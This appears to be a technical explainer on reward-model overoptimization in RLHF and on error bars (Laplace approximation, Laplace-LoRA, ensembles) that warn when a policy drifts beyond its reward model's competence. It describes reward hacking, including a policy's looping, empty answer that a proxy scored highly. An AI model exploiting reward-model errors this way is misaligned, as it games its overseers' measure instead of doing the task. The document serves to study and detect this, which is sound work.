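# Detecting when a policy drifts outside its reward model's region of competence

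## How a policy comes to produce answers its reward model cannot judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It is a standard way to turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant, largely because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the usual pipeline into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

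The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, typically between answers that earlier models wrote, while the policy keeps changing. The policy can later produce kinds of answers that nobody compared, and the reward model will still give them scores that look no different from reliable ones. The reward model's region of competence is the set of prompts and answers on which its scores are reliable enough to optimize against. The practical question is whether a reward model can give each score an error bar that widens when the policy leaves that region.

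### Learning a score from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a feature vector z, which contains 4,096 numbers in a model such as LLaMA 7B. The new layer computes the score r(x,y) as a weighted sum of those numbers.

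Nobody tells the network what score an answer deserves, since the training data contain only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links the choices to scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log sigmoid(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset, where r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, y_w is the answer the annotator chose, and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer leads by a wide margin, and it grows roughly in proportion to the margin when the rejected answer leads.

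This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning on its own. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of answers unlike any in the data, so those scores depend on how the network extrapolates.

### Optimizing against the score

In the reinforcement-learning stage, developers usually maximize

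E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, the model from which training starts. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge, and the coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that this objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β). With β at 0.5, if one answer scores two points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e⁴, or about 55, times what it was under π_ref. The factor is the same whether the two points reflect real quality or an error of the reward model.

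Best-of-n sampling needs no training of the policy at all. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The literature commonly gives its distance from the reference policy as

KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

which comes to 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has just two possible answers, equally likely, and the reward model favours one of them. However large n becomes, the selected answer can never be more than twice as likely as before, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the single likeliest answer is far below one, as it may well be for long free text and modest n.

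Both methods search for high-scoring answers, so they find answers the reward model overrates as well as good ones. High average accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak reassurance. Liu and colleagues stress that what matters is the reward model's error on the answers the optimizer picks.

### Overoptimization

Most later work copies an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for measuring how far one can optimize against a reward model, so the team replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and then optimized policies against the proxies. Since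 the gold model could score any answer at little expense, they could measure how the gold score, their stand-in for true quality, changed as the proxy score rose.

The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold reward with two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

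The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, a policy at four times the optimal KL has lost everything it gained. The team chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on a fresh run up to n = 60,000, and it still fit. Larger proxies had smaller b, so their curves declined later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

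The same pattern has since appeared in quite different set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the policy directly from comparisons, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the proxy-and-gold design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how far a policy can usefully be optimized with a given amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The sensible KL budget therefore grows only with that logarithm, and doubling the dataset raises it by about 0.7 nats. In their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted form fitted well. A plain logarithm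 fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies, but under either form the peak moves outward slowly as labels are added.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer that a policy produced long after its gold score had peaked. The policy had been trained against a proxy reward model of 70 million parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The answer names no company. It starts with general remarks on transparency and compliance and ends in a loop of "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored it 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9. The proxy's error is clearer from the training run, where its scores kept rising through a stretch in which the gold scores collapsed. The eight-point gap does not itself measure error, because the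 scores have no natural zero.

Gao and colleagues use Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, to explain why the gold reward falls. They expect that the fall comes mainly from answers outside the reward model's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is their interpretation of the curves, and the experiment did not isolate the cause. By contrast, if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would partly select for noise. Each extra proxy point would then add only Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of a gold point, or half a point if the variances are equal, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall.

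### The edge of the region of competence

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how accurately a reward model judges answers unlike those it was trained on. They modelled which next words the answers in its training data make possible in each context, and called an answer unsupported if it contained any word outside that set. They then paired answers the policy produced during RLHF with the initial model's answers to the same prompts, and checked the reward model's choices against those of a gold model, which served as ground truth. The reward model chose correctly 75.91% of the time on supported answers, about as often as on its ordinary test set, but only 58.10% of the time on unsupported ones, where guessing gives 50%. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, so some of the gap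 may reflect how heavily the policy had already optimized them, but a drift warning has to work on heavily optimized answers anyway.

A reward model's region of competence has no sharp boundary, and some departures from it reduce its accuracy more than others. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, cite an experiment in which replacing some words of the answers with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%, while translating the prompts into other languages cut it only to 70.29%.

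Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift: the inputs change while the correct label for each input stays the same. People's opinion of the looping answer about companies would have been just as low before training as after it. The policy merely made such answers common. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, turn the idea into a bound. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most

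C × (root-mean-square error on the training distribution), where C = √(1 + χ²).

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy's prompts and answers have moved from the training ones. It averages the square of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so it becomes very large when the policy favours something very rare in training. C is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in answers. This matters in practice because new users can trigger a monitor's alarm as easily as a drifting policy can. If the policy produces answers that had no chance of appearing in the training data, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

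### Why KL divergence is a poor measure of competence

Training runs already log the KL divergence, so it is tempting to use it as the alarm. An invented case shows the trouble. Let the reward model's training answers come from the reference policy, and take two new policies:

- The reference policy words its answer in one of two ways, half the time each. The new policy always uses the first. KL is 0.69 and C is 1.4.
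- The new policy gives 5% of its answers in a form that the reference policy produces once in a million. KL is 0.49 and C is about 50.

The first policy has moved further in KL, but the reward model was trained on many answers like that policy's, whereas a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would most likely contain no example of the rare form. KL takes the logarithm of the probability ratio, which compresses the large ratios that indicate missing data.

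Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization when the comparisons cover the possible answers unevenly. They obtain better theoretical guarantees by adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward at small KL divergence from the model it started from, while being no more useful than that model, if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. The reward models tested in that paper appeared light-tailed, so the result describes what can happen under a KL penalty rather than what typically happens.

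Gao and colleagues had already found KL to be a poor measure of optimization. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization, and they pointed out that a policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. In their runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, though they thought this might depend on the training settings. The team said in a comment under the LessWrong post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* that they used KL mostly because earlier work had.

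Developers often collect comparisons from a mixture of models, so the region of competence need not centre on the reference policy. A penalty for leaving the reference policy, including one based on chi-squared divergence, can then hold the policy back from good answers that the reward model could score accurately, as Dai and colleagues argue. A ratio of probabilities also does not measure how well the reward model generalizes. The reward model may handle a new topic well because the topic resembles familiar ones in the ways that matter, but finding out requires examining the reward model itself.

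### What an uncertainty signal can get right

A reward model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement or noise in the labels. If two answers are equally good, annotators will split evenly, and collecting more labels won't resolve the split. When Aouad and colleagues drew their labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels, even though the answers were the same. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and more data would reduce it. This is the kind that should grow as a policy leaves the reward model's region of competence.

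The Bradley-Terry probability does not distinguish known disagreement among people from a lack of relevant training data. A value of 50% may mean either, and the network can even return 99% for a pair of answers unlike anything in its training data. One way to tell these cases apart is to use a posterior over weights, a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters given its data. Many settings of the weights fit the training comparisons about equally well, and the more their scores for a new answer differ, the higher the epistemic uncertainty.

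Whether the scatter is a useful warning depends on what it is used for, because a signal can do one of three things well and another badly. It may rank errors well, giving wrong verdicts more uncertainty than right ones. AUROC, the usual measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal may also be calibrated, so that verdicts with a stated 20% chance of error are wrong 20% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Or the signal may detect unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the reward model gets them wrong.

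In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, 20 have answers in a format absent from the training data. The reward model misjudges 4 of these 20 and 16 of the other 80, an error rate of 20% in each group.

| Signal | AUROC for wrong verdicts | ECE | AUROC for unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of error on each wrong verdict, 1% on each right one | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance of error on every verdict | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
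| A flag on every answer in the unfamiliar format | 0.5 | no probability given | 1.0 |

The signal in the top row would be ideal for choosing which verdicts a person should recheck, but its percentages would badly mislead anyone who took them at face value. The constant 20% is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot identify bad verdicts because it is the same for all of them. The flag catches every novel answer but does not help find errors, because in this case the reward model does no worse on the new format than on the old.

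For a score with an error bar, the counterpart of ECE is interval coverage, which measures how often the intervals contain the gold score and should be 90% for 90% intervals. Overall coverage can hide failures on heavily optimized answers. If the intervals contain the gold score for 98% of 900 ordinary answers but only 18% of 100 heavily optimized ones, overall coverage is still exactly 90%.

For this reason the informative tests use the policy's own answers, gathered while it trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports such a test on questions with an answer key, where the reward is a judge's probability that the answer is correct. Over 25,600 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in training, that probability separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.956. In a separate measurement, it tracked the policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as a conventional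 judge did. Its average stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. However, 100 steps is a short run, and questions with an answer key are an easier test than open-ended ones like the question about the company.

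## Getting an error bar from one trained reward model: the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation estimates a posterior over weights from a single trained reward model. The more direct method is to train many reward models and see how much their scores differ. The approximation measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the comparisons constrain the weights tightly in that direction. If it stays nearly flat, quite different weights would have fitted the comparisons almost as well.

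Pierre-Simon Laplace published the mathematics in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in the early 1990s. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) argues that deep-learning researchers neglected the method because they wrongly believed that it required too much computation, was hard to implement and gave worse results than newer methods. The method requires no change to training, so a developer can add error bars to a finished reward model, even a downloaded one. The developer does need the comparisons that the model was trained on, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are often unavailable for another organization's reward model.

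### From one set of weights to a distribution

Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of a set of weights θ proportional to the product of two factors. The first is the probability of the annotators' choices under those weights, which the Bradley-Terry model supplies. The second is the prior, which describes how plausible the weights were before any data came in. The usual prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ for every weight, where λ is the prior precision. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives, up to a constant,

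L(θ) = Σ −log sigmoid(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The first term is the ordinary reward-model loss, summed over the comparisons rather than averaged. The second penalizes large weights, which many training recipes already do through weight decay. Training that reaches the minimum of L therefore ends at θ̂, the posterior's highest point.

The next step is to find the width of the posterior around that point. The slope of L is zero at a minimum, so a second-order expansion leaves only the curvature:

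L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. Its mean is θ̂ and its covariance is H⁻¹. With a single weight and a curvature of 25, for example, the standard deviation is 1/√25, or 0.2. The prior adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so H has an inverse even where the data carry no information. (The printed Hessian in Daxberger and colleagues' paper subtracts the prior's term, but the correct sign is plus.)

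The scale of λ is easy to get wrong. If the training code averages the loss over n comparisons before adding the penalty, the matching precision in H is nλ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods for reward models, defines its loss as an average and its Hessian as a sum, but uses the same symbol λ in both. Its main training set has about 62,000 comparisons, so the matching values of λ differ by a factor of about 62,000.

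### From weights to scores

A posterior over weights is useful only if it leads to a distribution over scores. One could draw weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each draw, but Daxberger and colleagues report that this can work poorly when H is itself an approximation. The usual alternative replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights:

r_θ(x,y) ≈ r_θ̂(x,y) + Jᵀ(θ − θ̂),

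where J is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian. The score's mean is then the one the trained model already gives, and its variance is JᵀH⁻¹J. The variance is large when the score depends on weights that the comparisons barely constrain.

The simplest version treats only the last layer as uncertain and takes the rest of the network as given. The score is then θᵀz, where z is the feature vector, so J is just z and the straight-line formula is exact. The Hessian also has an explicit form:

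H = Σ w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and w = p(1 − p), where p is the reward model's probability for the annotator's choice. The variance of a score is zᵀH⁻¹z. Each comparison adds curvature only along the difference between its two answers' feature vectors. The weight w is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, 0.20 when they differ by one point and 0.007 when they differ by five, so comparisons with a large score gap add little curvature.

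This version takes very little compute. For 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, whereas the full Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter network would have 49 billion billion. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that after one pass over the training data to build H, each error bar takes a single forward pass and a multiplication whose number of operations grows with the square of the number of features. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) used a head of only about 512 parameters on a frozen language model in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, so they could compute the Hessian exactly.

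*RewardUQ* saves further effort by leaving out w in its experiments. The weights change whenever the head changes, so a developer who keeps adding comparisons would otherwise have to recompute the whole sum each time. But leaving out w is equivalent to setting it to 1, which is at least four times its true value. This makes the error bars at most half their proper width in directions that the data cover well.

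The factor w also makes the result depend on how training ended. Standard fine-tuning often omits the prior, and *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian fine-tuning methods, describes it as common to centre the Gaussian on whatever checkpoint fine-tuning produced. Suppose a training set has 100 comparisons, each between two answers that differ by one unit of a single feature, and annotators always prefer the answer with more of it. With λ = 1, the posterior peaks at a lead of 3.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Without the prior there is no finite optimum, because a larger lead always lowers the loss. If training stops at a lead of 10 points, w is about 0.00005 and the data add almost no curvature. The formula then returns a standard deviation of 1.0, the same as with no data.

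### Why a single score has no meaningful error bar

Liu and colleagues note that uncertainty in RLHF can apply to several quantities, including a parameter of the reward model, the probability that one answer beats another, and the value of a whole policy. The score of a single answer is a poor choice for a drift warning, although it seems the natural one.

The reason is that scores have no natural zero, and the zero can even differ from prompt to prompt. We can add any function s(x) of the prompt alone to the reward, for example raising every answer to one prompt by ten points and lowering every answer to another by four. Annotators always compare answers to the same prompt, so the preference probabilities stay the same. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that uncertainty about a single score is an ill-posed problem, because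 even infinitely many comparisons would not determine the score.

Any feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value in z⁺ and z⁻, so it cancels in their difference. The data therefore add no curvature to the Hessian for that feature, and its weight keeps its full prior variance under the Laplace approximation, however large the training set becomes.

Xu and colleagues respond by training a model that reads both answers together and predicts the difference directly, with a Gaussian-process layer whose uncertainty decides which pairs go to a stronger judge. With an ordinary reward model, it is enough to put the error bar on a difference between two answers to the same prompt:

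Var[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] = (z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′).

Anything the two answers share cancels, including the prompt offset. Policy training mostly uses differences too. In the algorithm that Ono and colleagues study, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Under a last-layer Laplace posterior, the standard deviation s of the advantage A comes from the same formula, with the group's average feature vector in place of z′. The posterior probability that A has the wrong sign is Φ(−|A|/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

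### A worked example

Suppose the feature vector has three entries: one that depends only on the prompt, one for the answer's quality, and one for a style that never appears in the training data. The training set contains 100 pairs whose answers differ by one unit of quality and nothing else, so each difference is (0,1,0). Annotators choose the better answer 73 times out of 100. With λ = 1, training gives quality a weight of 0.95 and the other two entries a weight of zero, and w is 0.2 for every pair. The Hessian and its inverse are

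H = diag(1, 1 + 100 × 0.2, 1) = diag(1, 21, 1)

H⁻¹ = diag(1, 0.048, 1).

A good answer in a familiar style has features (3,1,0). The variance of its score is 3² × 1 + 1² × 0.048 = 9.05, and the standard deviation is 3.0. Nearly all of the variance comes from the prompt entry. Subtracting the features of a worse answer to the same prompt, (3,0,0), leaves (0,1,0), so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of only 0.22.

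Now suppose the policy writes an equally good answer in the unseen style, (3,1,2). It differs from (3,0,0) by (0,1,2), so the difference in reward has variance 0.048 + 2² × 1 = 4.05 and a standard deviation of 2.0.

| Answer | SD of its score | Lead over (3,0,0) | SD of the lead | Chance that the lead has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style, (3,1,0) | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 7 in a million |
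| Unseen style, (3,1,2) | 3.6 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 32% |

The lead is the same in both rows, so an ordinary reward model would give both answers a 72% chance of beating the worse one. The error bar on the lead grows ninefold, which is the warning we want. The error bar on the score grows by only a fifth, and a monitor could easily miss that change because this error bar also varies between prompts. For example, the score for a familiar answer to a prompt whose first entry is 5 has a standard deviation of 5.0.

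Averaging the preference probability over the posterior would also give a weak signal. This lowers the probability from 72% to 64%, but ordinary disagreement among annotators could also produce a value of 64%. The standard deviation of the lead is a more specific signal because it reflects missing data. It would drop from 2.0 to 0.49 if the developer collected another 100 pairs that differed by one unit of style, again with w = 0.2.

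The calculation works only if it keeps the correlation between the two scores. Treating them as independent and adding their variances would give the familiar pair a standard deviation of 4.2 instead of 0.22. *RewardUQ* also ignores this correlation when it bounds preference probabilities, because it pairs the highest plausible score for one answer with the lowest plausible score for the other. With bounds one standard deviation either side of each score, this would put the familiar answer's lead anywhere between −5.1 and 7.0. Almost all of that range comes from a prompt entry that cannot affect which answer wins.

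The error bars also depend on the comparison answer. A group average works for checking whether a particular update has the right sign. But if the policy has drifted until every answer in the group has two units of the unseen style, the style cancels along with the prompt, and the error bars shrink to the size they have for familiar answers. A drift monitor therefore needs a fixed comparison, such as an answer from the reference policy, to detect this shared drift, even if the training algorithm uses group averages.

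### When the network discards the unfamiliar feature

The warning in the example depends on the third entry of z. If the network maps the unseen style to zero, the new answer has the same feature vector as the familiar one, (3,1,0), and the standard deviation of its lead falls back to 0.22. If the network shrinks the style from 2 to 0.2, it is 0.30. No choice of head, prior or Hessian can recover information that earlier layers have discarded.

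Reward-model training encourages features that separate chosen answers from rejected ones, and it gives the network no reason to keep a feature that never differed between them. Such a feature may survive from pretraining, since a language model has to represent many kinds of text, but this is not guaranteed. *RewardUQ* found that uncertainty heads on frozen features did better when the features came from a model already tuned as a reward model than from a general-purpose one. That supports choosing a backbone suited to the task, but it does not show that the features retain every novelty a policy might later exploit.

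Xu and colleagues try to preserve differences by applying spectral normalization to the output layer of each transformer block, which limits how strongly that layer can stretch its input. Each block adds its output to its input, so keeping the output small makes it harder for the block to cancel a difference already present in the input.

A linear head has another weakness when the policy pushes a familiar feature to an extreme. Suppose the second entry measures length instead of quality, and annotators usually preferred the longer answer within the range they saw. An answer ten units longer than its rival gets a lead of 9.5 points with a standard deviation of 2.2. Both are ten times their former values, so the calculated chance of a wrong sign is still 7 in a million. An alarm based on that chance would therefore never flag the answer, though one based on the standard deviation could. If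 the benefit of length levels off or reverses outside the training range, a straight line no longer fits, and the posterior doesn't account for this error because it covers only uncertainty about the slope.

### Laplace-LoRA

The last-layer version treats all the weights before the head as certain. One way to relax this assumption without handling billions of weights is to use LoRA adapters. LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, adapters of rank 8 have about 66,000 numbers to train instead of 17 million.

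Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to these adapters and called the method Laplace-LoRA. Their version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 had about 6 million adapter weights spread through the network. A full Hessian over them would still have 36 trillion entries, so the method approximates it in stages:

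- The Fisher information matrix replaces the part of the Hessian that comes from the data. It averages products of gradients of the log-probability over the outcomes that the model itself predicts. Unlike the raw Hessian of a deep network, it can never have negative curvature, which would imply a negative variance.
- A block-diagonal structure ignores correlations between layers. It treats the two thin matrices of each adapter as separate layers as well.
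- Kronecker factoring (KFAC) builds each block from two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. An 8 × 4,096 adapter matrix would need a block of about a billion entries. Its two factors need about 17 million.
- A low-rank approximation compresses the larger factor, which would otherwise take as much memory as the pretrained matrix that LoRA was meant to leave alone. The method builds this compressed form directly and never stores the full factor.

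Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix takes less computation, but it treats the weights as independent. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues found that this did not consistently improve calibration, and Daxberger and colleagues found it did much worse than KFAC on image classification. This is unsurprising, since many changes to individual weights offset one another and leave the score unchanged.

With KFAC, the method added 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning. It added 2–14% to the running time, but that included computing the curvature ten times. The team estimated that computing it once would add about 1%.

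In the 2024 work that produced the looping answer about companies, Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to their proxy reward model after ordinary training. This gave each prompt-answer pair a Gaussian distribution over its score, and they used the variance to lower uncertain rewards. Because this is the variance of a single score, it includes the prompt's contribution. To remove that offset, one would use the difference between the two answers' gradients, J(x,y) − J(x,y′), in place of the difference between their feature vectors.

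Software now handles most of these steps. Daxberger and colleagues released a library for the PyTorch framework, and *laplax* (2025) provides one for JAX.

### Choosing the prior precision

The prior precision λ can look like a minor technical setting, but in directions the data don't cover it determines the whole size of the warning. In the worked example, holding w at 0.2, changing λ has these effects:

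| λ | SD of the lead, familiar style | SD of the lead, unseen style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

A developer who checked only the familiar column would find all three settings about equally good.

There are two standard ways to choose λ. One maximizes the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training choices averaged over weights drawn from the prior. The Laplace approximation gives a closed formula for this that needs no held-out data. The other picks the λ that gives the best predictions on a validation set.

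Neither provides direct evidence about an unseen direction. In the marginal likelihood, the unseen style has the same curvature before and after training, so its contribution cancels. In the example, the marginal likelihood peaks very close to λ = 1 because the weight on quality, the only one the data constrain, is about 1. The prior then applies the same scale to the style, which amounts to assuming that unfamiliar features matter about as much as familiar ones. That is a reasonable guess, but the warning's calibration depends on it. A validation set drawn from the same source as the training data also lacks the unseen style. Daxberger and colleagues mention that some researchers also tune the prior with deliberately unfamiliar data, which helps to the extent that those data resemble what the policy will eventually produce.

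Results on ordinary test data also depend heavily on this choice. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on a medium-sized version of Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense. They tried Laplace on all the adapters and on the output layer alone, and measured ECE:

| How they chose λ | No Laplace | Output layer only | All adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.230 | 0.226 | 0.074 |
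| Validation data | 0.249 | 0.038 | 0.048 |

A Laplace approximation on the output layer looks almost useless in the first row but comes out slightly ahead in the second. The rows also differ in how much data the model trained on and when training stopped, but calibration without Laplace was similar in both, so the choice of λ probably explains most of the change. The advantage of covering all the adapters is therefore less clear than the first row suggests. Daxberger and colleagues, working mainly with images, found that the last layer alone usually did better when they applied Laplace after training.

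Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, did nearly as well on the same questions, with an ECE of 0.063. It divides all of a model's outputs by one constant fitted on validation data, so it cannot distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A low ECE on ordinary data is therefore not evidence that an error bar will widen when a policy drifts.

### What the approximation leaves out

The Gaussian is based on the curvature at θ̂, so it describes only the weights around that one solution. A neural network's loss usually has many separate minima, and another training run might end in one that fits the comparisons equally well but scores unfamiliar answers differently. Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though in their experiments a single solution was often competitive with methods that explore several. Those experiments used classifiers on fixed test sets, where no optimizer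 was searching for inputs on which the solutions disagree.

The approximation also treats the weights in any layer it leaves out as known exactly. Ono and colleagues prove that, for a reward model with a linear head, the squared sensitivity of an advantage to small changes in all the weights equals a part due to the head plus a part due to the layers beneath it. The second part cannot be negative, so measuring the head alone can only understate the total. Similarly, for Gaussian posteriors with a common prior, fixing some of the weights can reduce the variance of a score but never increase it. Ono and colleagues also found that answers whose advantages were robust to changes in the head tended to be robust to changes in the whole network, so the head may still usefully rank answers by uncertainty when its error bars are too narrow. Laplace-LoRA reduces this underestimation but doesn't eliminate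 it, because the pretrained weights beneath the adapters remain fixed.

The posterior also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. In the standard version, every answer has one true score and all disagreement among annotators is random noise around it. People's preferences may not fit a single scale. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If the training set contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B and 1,000 of B with C, but none of A with C, the model will score A about 1.7 points above C. This implies an 84% chance that an annotator prefers A to C, but the true figure is 30%. The Laplace standard deviation on the 1.7 points is only about 0.1, and more comparisons of these two pairs would narrow it further.

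*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy whose answers the annotators compared. As the policy drifts, the best-fitting reward model changes, but the posterior stays concentrated around the one that fit the old answers.

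## Getting an error bar from several models: ensembles, adapters and dropout

The Laplace approximation describes only weights near one trained solution. A developer can instead train an ensemble of several reward models and use the spread of their scores as the error bar.

In Bayesian terms, each member stands in for one draw from the posterior over weights. Let d_k = r_k(x,y) − r_k(x,y′) be the lead that member k gives answer y over another answer y′ to the same prompt. With K members, the estimated lead and its variance are

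d̄ = (1/K) Σ d_k and u² = (1/(K−1)) Σ (d_k − d̄)².

Ensemble members correspond only loosely to samples from a posterior. Ordinary training searches for weights with a low loss and does not sample them in proportion to their posterior probability, so the members' spread depends on what the developer varies between them.

### Giving the members a common zero

The formula uses leads because each member can learn its own offset for each prompt. Suppose one member scores two answers 6 and 5, a second scores them 1 and 0, and a third scores them −4 and −5. The standard deviation of the first answer's score is 5, yet all three members give it a lead of one point.

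Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this offset during training by adding a small multiple of (r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))² to the loss, which pulls the two scores in each comparison towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. However, the penalty acts only on training prompts, so centring on new prompts depends on the network generalising. Subtracting each member's score for a fixed comparison answer removes the offset exactly on any prompt.

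### Four ways to build an ensemble

Training several complete reward models is the most compute-intensive way to get an error bar. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random output layer and fine-tuned all its weights. They also used bootstrapping, which gives each model a different random version of the dataset. Each comparison had an equal chance of counting twice or not at all, drawn separately for each model.

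An ensemble needs less compute and memory if its members are small heads on one frozen network. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads, each a small network with layers of 128 units. With 4,096 features, each head has about half a million weights, and one pass through the large network serves all 20. But every head receives the same feature vector, so the ensemble, like the last-layer Laplace method, misses any information the frozen layers have discarded.

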